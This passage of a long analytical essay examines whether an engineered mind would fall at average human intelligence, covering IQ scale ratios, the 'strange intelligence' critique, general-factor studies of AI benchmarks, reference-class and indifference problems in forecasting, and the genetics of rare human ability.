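Alexander then imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, but humans now span most of the scale below Einstein. A project that reached 20 in five years and kept up the same pace would enter the human range after twelve and a half years and take more than 37 years to cross it. Alexander invented these scores to explain why chess programs took decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. With scores like these, a wide human range is consistent with common beliefs about mice and chimpanzees.

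### Is the ablest person twice as intelligent as the average?

People who think the human range is narrow sometimes argue from IQ. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, so roughly eight such people should be alive today. At 15 points per standard deviation, their IQ is 100 + 6 × 15 = 190. By this reasoning, the ablest people alive would be only about twice as intelligent as the average person, and a technology that kept doubling its performance would go from the average to the top of the range in a single doubling.

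The calculation fails because IQ has no true zero, so the ratio changes with the mean and standard deviation the test maker chooses.

| Scale | Average person | Six SDs above | Ratio | Six SDs below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 100, SD 15 | 100 | 190 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Mean 100, SD 25 | 100 | 250 | 2.5 | −50 |
| Mean 50, SD 10 | 50 | 110 | 2.2 | −10 |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | 0 | 6 | undefined | −6 |

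The last column shows the problem. On the usual scale, the most able person would be 19 times as intelligent as the least able, which hardly suggests a narrow range. On the other scales, the least able person would have negative intelligence.

None of this shows that the human range is wide. A ratio is meaningful only for a quantity with a true zero, such as brain volume. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, a ratio of only 1.4. That range looks wider when compared with chimpanzee brains, which run from 275 to 500 cubic centimeters. The largest of the men's brains exceeded the smallest by 450 cubic centimeters, and the smallest exceeded the largest chimpanzee brain by 550, which is not much more. But brain volume is a poor proxy for intelligence. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for only about 9% of the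 variation in scores.

Chalmers's gains of 10% and 5% also assume a scale with a true zero, so the total of 21% is a poor guide to how far beyond people such a series would end.

### Room, width and speed

Writers on this side often make three claims without separating them: that there is a lot of room above the ablest human, that the human range is narrow, and that a developing technology will cross it quickly. *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes all three in one sentence, calling the human level "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker".

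Each of these claims can be true without the others. On Alexander's imaginary scale the human range is wide, but the scale could extend far above 200. Machines could take a long time to cross a narrow range if the last stretch were hard to engineer, and they could cross a wide one quickly if progress sped up. Alexander raises the last possibility, suggesting that if evolution took humans so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

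The claim that there is room above the human range is the best supported of the three. It is consistent with the case for an average mind, which doesn't depend on an upper limit to intelligence.

The claim about width doesn't directly contradict it either. Even if all of humanity is a dot on Yudkowsky's line, a copy of a randomly chosen volunteer still has a 68% chance of an IQ between 85 and 115. But a narrow range does cast doubt on the premise that an engineered mind will fall within the human range at all. The copied volunteer does so by construction, but anyone who expects the same of a trained or designed mind has to explain why it would end up in such a small range.

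The claim about speed conflicts with the average-mind argument only if that argument is a forecast of where engineered minds will end up. The extension premise could be true even if a team's first success were average, because AI+ would be a later system, perhaps decades later. In Bostrom's version, an average mind would be the best available for only moments.

Engineered minds that do land inside the human range on the way up may also be spread across it differently from people. Suppose that the range runs from IQ 40 to 160, that each point takes the same amount of engineering (which nobody has shown), and that each new system scores 30 points higher than the last. Four successive systems will then land in the range, one in each 30-point stretch, and the first will score below 70. A system picked at random from the four has a 25% chance of being within 15 points of 100, compared with 68%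 for a random person, and a 1 in 8 chance of scoring above 145, compared with 1 in 741.

So the odds can change a great deal even if no machine ever passes Einstein. A mind's place would depend on how long the technology spends at each level, not on how many people are at that level. To get back to 68%, someone who expects an average mind would need a reason for progress to slow near IQ 100 in particular.

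## The case that an engineered mind has no single place on the human scale

People who predict that an engineered mind will have an IQ of 100 and people who predict that it will surpass Einstein both assume that it will have one overall level of intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper from February 2026. If they are right, there may be no answer to whether a mind built very differently from ours is average or a genius.

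### The linear model

They argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, which assumes that a single scale orders all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. In its usual version, narrow AI such as a chess program is below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about level with them, and superintelligence is far above. The model doesn't specify how fast progress will be, but a graph of intelligence rising exponentially depends on the model because its vertical axis needs a single quantity.

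Chilson and Schwitzgebel think "human level" is a poor marker on a scale of intelligence. It shifts, since people treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it. It is also vague. Someone could list every kind of mental task, give each a weight, test a system and calculate an overall score of 3.56, but another list with other weights would be about as reasonable and could give a very different score. The marker also favors whatever our species is good at. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

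Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter started from a similar idea and produced a single number by giving simpler environments more weight. That rule is principled but still a choice, and their measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program for an environment, depends partly on the programming language. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any weighting could avoid being arbitrary.

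They call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us. Outward familiarity means acting as we do, and inward familiarity means doing so by the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met. A strange intelligence can be far better than people in one domain and far worse in another. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

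This argument applies mainly to minds that people train or design. It hardly affects the copied volunteer, because a faithful copy of a person's brain would be familiar in both its behavior and its inner workings.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems". Such systems are more general than a chess program and surpass people in several ways, but they have weaknesses that normal adults lack. Schneider reserves the term "strict AGI" for a system that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. Even if engineers fixed every weakness in the chatbots, they would have to make them worse at some things to meet that standard. So AI could become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could be caught off guard.

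Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but other parts of its thinking are weaker than ours. This challenges Yudkowsky's placement of minds on a line from the mouse to Einstein. Kelly also argues that engineers can't optimize everything at once, so a mind that does everything will perform worse than specialized minds at their own tasks.

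### How the weights decide the score

Psychologists can summarize a person with one number because human abilities correlate. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An average that high counts against the psychologist Howard Gardner's view, cited by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, that intellectual skills correlate poorly even among people.

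An engineered mind might be far above people on some tasks and below them on others. For example, it might score at the 99th human percentile on vocabulary, arithmetic and recall of facts, but at the 5th percentile on spatial puzzles and learning from a single example. It would then be 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean on the first three abilities and 1.64 below it on the other two.

To give this mind an IQ, a tester takes a weighted average of the five results and compares it with the same weighted average for people. If the weights w add up to 1, and every pair of abilities correlates at r among people, the mind's overall position in standard deviations is

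z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(r + (1 − r) Σ wᵢ²)

The top line is the mind's weighted average, and the bottom line is how much that average varies among people. The table uses r = 0.5 and divides the weight equally within each group of abilities.

| Weight on the three strong abilities | Weight on the two weak abilities | Human percentile | IQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 99.8 | 143 |
| 80% | 20% | 97 | 129 |
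| 60% (all five equal) | 40% | 83 | 114 |
| 40% | 60% | 47 | 99 |
| 20% | 80% | 15 | 84 |
| 0% | 100% | 3 | 72 |

The mind is the same in every row. With 40% of the weight on its strong abilities, its IQ is 99, so a forecast of "about average" would look correct even though the mind isn't close to average at anything.

The same change of weights makes much less difference to people. Among people whose abilities correlate at 0.5, totals with the 80/20 and 20/80 weights would correlate at 0.88, so most people who rank high on one would also rank high on the other. If the five abilities were unrelated, the two totals would correlate at only 0.48. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 15 trillion would be at least as strong as this mind on those three abilities and at least as weak on those two. The curve is unreliable that far out, and brain injuries can produce odd profiles, but IQ tests were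 not designed for test-takers like this.

Choosing which tests to include also sets the weight of each ability. A battery with six verbal tests and one spatial test favors verbal ability even if every test counts equally. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that intelligence tests include only tasks people can do, which in effect gives everything else a weight of zero. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that researchers who look for a human-style general factor in AI also adopt value judgments about which human abilities matter.

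A tester doesn't have to take an average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention formulas in which enough incompetence at important tasks keeps the overall score low, however brilliant the system is elsewhere. The strictest such formula would count only the weakest ability, which would put this mind at the 5th percentile.

The weights given to different abilities are not entirely arbitrary when the ranking has a purpose. Economists combine thousands of prices into one index by weighting them according to what households spend. Similarly, an employer who wants a system for legal research has good reason to give reading more weight than spatial puzzles. An engineered mind can have a definite rank for that purpose and a different one for another. But the question of where it falls between average minds and geniuses is about general capability, and there is no specific purpose to settle the weights.

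### A general factor across AI models

Machines' abilities may correlate too. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 language models, AI systems trained on text, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. The tests had little measurement error, which raises correlations. They also left out spatial ability, short-term memory and speed, and a narrow set of tests tends to make a general factor look stronger.

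*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

On these figures, AI models' abilities are more closely correlated than people's are. But this doesn't give a model a place in the human range, because a correlation among models' scores doesn't measure how the models compare with people. Suppose three models are at the 90th, 95th and 99th human percentiles for vocabulary and at the 2nd, 5th and 10th for spatial puzzles. Their scores on the two tests correlate almost perfectly, and one factor that ranks the models against each other accounts for nearly all the variance. Yet each model is better than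 most people at vocabulary and worse than most at spatial puzzles, so its IQ would still depend on how much weight each test gets.

The factor also has different causes in models than in people. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so models are not independent draws from a population. Later models are better than early ones at everything. Many models also learn from overlapping text, and developers work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

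Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. Testing children aged 5 to 15 without allowing for age would create a similar problem, because the older children would do better at nearly everything.

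A fairly strong general factor still remains after both corrections, which is some evidence against Kelly's trade-offs. If gaining one skill meant losing another, many pairs of tasks should correlate negatively among models of the same size. In Kearns's data, only some pairs did, and only slightly. But models of the same size can differ in how much training they had, so the data don't rule out trade-offs when total training compute is fixed.

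Krakauer reports trade-offs because 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative after the general factor was subtracted, with an average of −0.24. But the method would produce almost exactly this average even without trade-offs. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, so subtracting it leaves five remainders that sum to roughly zero for each model. Five such remainders with similar spreads must have an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer also thinks the factor weakened during 2024 as developers began to specialize, but that comparison used two groups of only seven models each.

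Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people more directly, by giving three adapted neuropsychological tests to ten models from 2025 and to small groups of people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored about 0.98 out of 1 once they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty had been remembering. The models had the record throughout, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version.

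People largely agreed about which versions of the tests were hard, with a median correlation of 0.79. For eight of the ten models, the pattern of difficulty was unrelated to the human one or ran opposite to it. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose patterns correlated with the human one at 0.72 and 0.79. These figures are rough because the study had so few people and models, but they suggest that models can share a strong general factor without sharing human strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the top models in the study, however, so this mismatch with people may not be permanent.

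### What a test result can show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about IQ tests already matters, because language models score above the human average on them. Giving a model a second version of the same test would reduce the role of luck, but it wouldn't show whether the model's ability is broad. To find that out, a tester would need different tasks, including some that nobody would bother to put in a test for people.

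The same caution applies to failures. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice and make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, found that these programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. This weakens critics' claim that such errors prove the program never understood what it was labeling. When a program mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat the mistake as a blind spot, like a human optical illusion, whereas the linear model would have to place the program far below us.

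This defense covers only failures on a single task or a small range of tasks, so failures across many unrelated tasks would still count against a system. Without that limit, the defense could excuse every failure as a blind spot, and no result could show that a system lacked general intelligence.

### An overall verdict without a percentile

Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks seem to take the opposite side in their *Nature* commentary. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for ability in several domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of thinking.

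They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In early 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two. They think it unfair to demand more of a machine, since we call individual people generally intelligent on much weaker evidence.

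Daily Nous quotes them as conceding that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They think we can recognize clear cases without one.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on the same site that good answers alone don't prove intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could in principle give them without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that the known process by which language models generate text explains their behavior, so there is no need to infer intelligence. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* also denies that benchmark results, fluency or even solutions to open mathematical problems show that general intelligence has arrived.

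Maudlin's example shows that behavior isn't the same as intelligence. Vannacci's argument is weaker, since a complete account of how neurons work would presumably explain human behavior too, and nobody would conclude that people aren't intelligent. Bergen also says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Daniel Story, another commenter, raised a problem more closely related to how tasks are weighted. The commentary first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task a person can do, but later excludes tasks that involve moving a body because requiring them would be biased towards humans. Excluding them may be fair, but it amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

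Even if Chen and colleagues are right that a model is generally intelligent, that doesn't show whether it is average or a genius. A system could win an olympiad medal, fail at something most children can do and still count as generally intelligent. Its IQ would depend on how those results were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept much of this, since they treat generality as a matter of degree, but they would resist turning a verdict of general intelligence into a rank.

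Some rankings don't depend on the weights. A mind that beats the average person at every ability is above average on any weighting, and a mind that beats the best person at every ability is beyond the human range. The weights matter when a mind is better than people at some abilities and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay uneven in this way, with people keeping some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from people. The difference in design is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but it doesn't show that the weakest ones will stay below human level. If all of a system's abilities keep improving, even its weakest could eventually pass the best human performance.

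## Which population an engineered mind should be compared with

Even if testers agree on weights for the different abilities and give every mind one overall score, the argument from rarity still requires a reason to treat an engineered mind as a random pick from humanity. Without one, the share of people at each level doesn't give the odds that the mind will fall at that level.

### The reference class problem

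A reference class is a set of cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn pointed out that every case belongs to many reference classes. One of his examples was a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. An insurer could estimate the man's chance of living another ten years from the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen or from the records of tuberculosis patients, and would get very different answers.

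The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if the insurer has records of enough of them. But the insurer could keep adding facts about the man until the class contained nobody else, leaving no statistics to use.

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for frequentism, the theory that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the other main theories of probability have it as well. As a partial remedy, he treats every probability as conditional on something. For example, given that a mind is a randomly chosen person, the chance that its IQ is above 145 is 1 in 741 on the normal curve. It remains an open question whether to rely on that condition for an engineered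 mind.

More data would only partly help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but can't solve it for any one of them. A team with its first engineered mind has only one case, so it can't check its forecasts the way a life insurer can, against what happened to thousands of customers.

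A forecaster can reasonably use a class to predict an outcome for one of its members if they know of no difference between that member and the rest that is relevant to the outcome. Copied, trained and designed minds vary greatly in how well they meet this condition.

### Copies, trained systems and designs

A copy of a person chosen at random passes, because the choice doesn't depend on anything about the person, but a copy of a volunteer might not. UK Biobank, a large British health study in which only about 5% of the people invited took part, shows how much volunteers can differ from everyone else. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* reports that participants averaged 13.6 years of education, against 12.6 for the census population eligible to join, and were less than half as likely to report poor health.

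Some of these volunteers later also volunteered for a brain and body scan. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) compared the 47,920 people who had been scanned with the roughly 450,000 who had not. The scanned group had scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on a two-minute reasoning test at recruitment, years before the scans. The gaps in memory and reaction time were 0.2 standard deviations or less.

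If people who agreed to brain copying were above average in general ability by 0.36 standard deviations, their mean IQ would be about 105. This small amount of selection would lower the chance that a copy's IQ was within 15 points of 100 only from 68% to 65%, but it would triple the chance that it was above 145, from 1 in 741 to about 1 in 240.

The copy also has to be faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate question from whether a model counts as an emulation, so a real emulation could perform much worse than the original brain. A system could also perform well for reasons unrelated to the brain. In September 2026, people used a newly released wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play video games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded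 a fly. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said it was overtrained on one music track and didn't generalize to others. A human version made this way would owe much of its score to the extra training, so the donor's place among people would be a poor guide to how the copy scored.

A trained system fails the test more clearly. The team knows that the system didn't grow from a human genome, that it may have processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that its makers kept adjusting it to improve its results. These differences could all affect its ability, so they are relevant even if the team doesn't know whether together they raise or lower it. A designed mind is even further from the human case, since its makers also chose how much it can remember and how it searches for answers.

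The Englishman in Venn's example belonged to both classes, but a trained system isn't a person, so it isn't in the human population. It does belong to a wider class of minds with broad abilities, but people fill that class mainly because, until recently, nobody could build any other kind. Similarly, every powered flyer was an animal before the first aircraft, but the speeds of birds would have been a poor guide to the speeds of aircraft.

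### Artifacts and earlier AI systems

An engineered mind could instead be compared with other things that engineers make, though their record is weak evidence about general capability because most of them do one job. The record is also mixed. Cranes lift more than any person, and cameras record events too fast for anyone to see. If these successes were typical, an engineered mind should pass beyond the human range once the technology matures. But artificial hearts are still worse than healthy natural ones after decades of work.

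Earlier AI systems are a better reference class for a trained mind by Reichenbach's rule, because they are a narrower group and developers have tested them extensively. Developers build each system to improve on earlier ones, so the next will probably score higher than the last. Where a trained mind falls relative to people therefore depends on when developers build it. The same general method might produce a below-average mind one year and an exceptional one a few years later. A single bell curve centered on 100 would describe that series poorly.

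This record is less useful for a mind built in a new way, and it doesn't help with a faithful copy of a person, which is better compared with the human population. There may be no single comparison class that suits every engineered mind.

### Spreading the odds over all possible minds

Someone who distrusts all of these classes could instead compare an engineered mind with all minds that could exist. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software. A program is a string of binary digits, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. There are infinitely many minds, because one could copy a mind whose favorite number is N, change the favorite number to N + 1, and repeat the process forever. Only about 100 billion human minds have ever existed, and Yampolskiy considers them very similar to one another.

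A mind drawn from this set would almost certainly not be human, but it could be about as able as a human. Counting minds doesn't show how likely that is, because Yampolskiy's procedure yields infinitely many minds with the ability of an average person, and also infinitely many with that of a genius or a mouse.

There is also no way to give every mind an equal chance, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If each mind had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

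One way around this is to give simpler minds more weight, for example by halving a mind's weight for every extra binary digit in its shortest program. The total is then finite, but the weights depend on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this can be for universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure that gives simpler environments more weight. By changing the idealized computer that defines simplicity, Leike and Hutter could bring the score of any computable agent as close as they liked to the maximum, and that of AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original computer, as close as they liked to the minimum. Their method puts heavy weight on an environment that stops all rewards as soon as an agent departs from a chosen way of behaving.

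Their result is about weights on environments, but weights on minds can be chosen just as freely. Anyone who wanted a genius to be likely could choose a language in which some genius has a very short program.

### The cube factory

A team might try to avoid infinity by considering only a limited range of ability and spreading the probability evenly across it. This uses the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named but did not favor. Under this principle, you give alternatives equal probabilities if you know of no reason to think one more likely than another. It works well when a prize is behind one of three doors, and each door gets a probability of one third.

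The principle works badly for quantities that people can measure in several ways, because it can give a different answer for each measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. Spreading the probability evenly over length gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's sides are shorter than half a foot. Cubes that small have faces with an area below a quarter of a square foot, so an even spread over area gives 1/4. Their volume is below an eighth of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8.

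The same thing happens with intelligence. Suppose a team knows only that its mind is somewhere between IQ 40 and IQ 160.

| What the team spreads the probability evenly over | Within 15 points of 100 | Above 145 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human percentiles | 68% | 1 in 759 |
| IQ points | 25% | 1 in 8 |
| Amount of ability, if it doubles every 15 points | 9% | 1 in 2 |

Nobody has shown that ability doubles every 15 points, but nobody has shown that equal numbers of points are equal amounts of ability either.

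Apart from the cutoff at 160, the top row gives the argument for expecting an average mind. An even spread over human percentiles is the human distribution, so ignorance supports expecting an average mind only if the team has a reason to treat percentiles in particular as equally likely. Copying a person chosen at random from the whole population provides that reason, because every percentile is then equally likely to be chosen. Training a system doesn't provide it, and neither does choosing at random among volunteers if they differ from everyone else.

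The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. This can give a single answer if we know which restatements of a problem leave it essentially unchanged. For intelligence, we would have to know whether to treat ranks, points or some other unit as basic, and psychologists haven't agreed on a unit of ability. Critics of the principle think it's better in such cases to give a range of probabilities, or no probability at all. In the table, the range for a score above 145 runs from 1 in 759 to 1 in 2, which is too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

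### Reasons to land near human level

An engineered mind could be near human level without being a random draw from the human population. The strongest reason to expect near-human intelligence is that the mind may be copied from a human, but a copy would be about as intelligent as the particular person copied. If the team copies a physicist, the population average hardly matters.

Training a system on human material is also a reason to expect it to resemble people, but its makers choose whose work to include, and the people who write physics papers are not average.

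An engineered mind might also fall in the human range because developers aim for human usefulness. A company that wants a system to do its accounts might stop improving it once it does them as well as an employee. But that employee is a trained accountant, and the average adult couldn't do the job. Human performance is also usually a minimum, since customers have reason to pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes than an accountant or finishes sooner. Makers of pocket calculators didn't stop at human speed. Developers would stop at human level only if further improvement were too expensive, customers didn't want it, or someone prevented it.

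These reasons support a particular center, but they don't justify assuming the human spread around it unless the minds are copied from randomly chosen people. If a company aims for the level of a competent accountant, its systems might vary around that target by 5 IQ points or by 50, depending on how well its engineers control the result. We can't infer that spread from how rare IQs above 145 are among people.

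### Allowing for the wrong population

A team might still think that the human distribution is probably the right one, without being certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include such doubt in a forecast. They were interested in reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe. The figure in a report holds only if its argument is sound, so the full probability is

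P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it isn't. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

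For an engineered mind, let X be an IQ above 145 and let A mean that the human distribution applies. Suppose the team has 90% confidence in A, so it puts 90% of the probability on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. It puts the other 10% on a curve with the same mean but a standard deviation of 60, to represent a mind whose level it can hardly predict. (Very high scores on the wider curve are extrapolations.) The chance of an IQ above 145 is 0.00135 on the human curve and 0.227 on the wider one, which gives

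0.9 × 0.00135 + 0.1 × 0.227 = 0.0239

or about 1 in 42. The team started with 1 in 741, and a 10% doubt about the population has made an exceptional mind almost eighteen times as likely. About 95% of the new figure comes from the wider curve.

| Confidence in the human curve | Within 15 points of 100 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 68% | 1 in 741 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 99% | 68% | 1 in 278 | 1 in 618 |
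| 90% | 63% | 1 in 42 | 1 in 63 |
| 50% | 44% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 13 |

The standard deviation of 60 is only an illustration, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If the alternative curve had a standard deviation of 30, the chance of an IQ above 145 would still be about 1 in 127. An unfamiliar kind of mind may be more likely to be bad at things than good at them, but even if the alternative curve had a mean of only 40, with a standard deviation of 60, the chance would be about 1 in 192, almost four times the human figure.

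The team would need more than 99.4% confidence in the human curve for it to remain the main source of the chance of a score above 145. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and they regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. The team would therefore have to trust its choice of population about as much as a typical published paper, or more, even though the case for treating a trained system as a random person is much weaker than the case for a typical paper's claims.

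This doubt about the population also means that less evidence is needed to show that the mind is above 145. The odds against that were 740 to 1 on the human curve alone, but are about 41 to 1 with 10% confidence in the wider curve. Test results for the mind are also evidence about which curve applies. If an error-free test put the mind at exactly 145, the team's confidence in the human curve should fall from 90% to 35%. The correction for regression to the mean would then be much smaller.

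The same reasoning applies to the lower tail, so on the 90% figures the chance of an IQ below 55 is also about 1 in 42. For the copied volunteer, most of the doubt is about copying errors, which would usually lower the score. A confident forecast that the copy won't be a genius is therefore much safer than the same forecast for a trained system.

The middle of the forecast changes much less. As Ord and colleagues point out, doubt about an argument makes little difference to a moderate probability. With 90% confidence in the human curve, the chance of being within 15 points of 100 falls only from 68% to 63%, and the most likely value is still 100.

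But the most likely IQ would hardly change even if the team had only 10% confidence in the human curve and put the other 90% on a curve with a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 60. It would be about 105, because the human curve is so narrow that it still produces the highest peak. Yet the mind would have a 54% chance of being above 145, and only an 18% chance of being within 15 points of 100.

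## Whether what is rare among people is hard to build

Whichever population a team compares its mind with, the argument from rarity also assumes that few builders would reach a level of ability that few people reach. This may be wrong, because something that rarely happens by chance can be easy to make on purpose. A hundred coin tosses hardly ever give seventy heads, but anyone can lay seventy coins heads up on a table. Whether genius is like this depends on why so few people have it, and part of the reason is genetic.

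### Why genius is rare

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in intelligence comes from differences in DNA. Twin and sibling studies put the share at 60 to 80%, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky et al., 2026). *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang et al., 2026) used whole genomes from UK Biobank and found 33% for a short reasoning test. A 2026 essay, *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, argues for within-family studies, which separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing and give 11 to 17%. Noise in the reasoning test probably explains some of the gap. Two attempts by the same person correlate at only about 0.6, so genes can't account for much of the variation in scores.

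The genetic share of differences in intelligence, however large it is, seems to come mostly from a very large number of DNA differences with small effects. In the largest study so far, of 490,700 people, van den Berg and colleagues linked intelligence scores to 620 common variants, places where people's DNA often differs. A common variant typically shifts a score by less than 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points.

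Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so every child gets a new combination of these variants. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) lists correlations between the IQs of relatives, from which we can work out the average gap between two people. Two strangers differ by about 17 points, two siblings raised together by about 12, and identical twins raised together, who have the same DNA, by about 7. Siblings probably differ more than identical twins mostly because of the shuffling of DNA. A genius's intelligence therefore depends a good deal on a lucky combination of variants, which breaks up again in the next generation.

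Some of the differences are faults. Every child is born with new mutations, and people with harmful ones tend to leave fewer descendants. A harmful variant's frequency settles where selection removes copies as fast as mutation creates them:

q ≈ μ / s

Here q is the share of all copies of the gene that have the fault, μ is the chance that mutation creates it in one generation, and s is the proportion by which each copy reduces its carrier's reproduction. If μ is 1 in 100 million, a variant that reduces reproduction by 1% per copy stays at about one in a million copies of the gene. Selection never removes all harmful variants, because mutation keeps creating new ones. Geneticists call the total of these variants the mutational load.

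*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) found no link between the number of rare protein-altering variants people carry and their intelligence, either at age 11 or in old age, in 1,596 Scots. Much larger studies have since found one. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) studied 76,783 people and found lower general ability in those with damaging variants in genes that tolerate damage poorly. Van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with test scores. In all 26, the variants lower scores, by roughly 4 to 15 IQ points.

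But these faults explain little of the ordinary range. Only about 1 participant in 200 had such a variant in any of the 26 genes. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, cite an estimate that rare variants in all protein-coding genes account for about 1% of the variation in adults' ability. In the British children they studied, a heavy load of gene-disabling variants lowered IQ 3.9 times as much near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top at age 4, though they found no clear difference by age 16. Rare variants elsewhere in the genome add more. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* attributes about a quarter of the genetic variation that Wainschtein and colleagues measured for intelligence to all rare variants, and suggests that even this may be too high.

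The evidence suggests that the average person differs from a genius in thousands of small ways, many of them perhaps slightly harmful, rather than in having one broken part.

### A genome with every favorable variant

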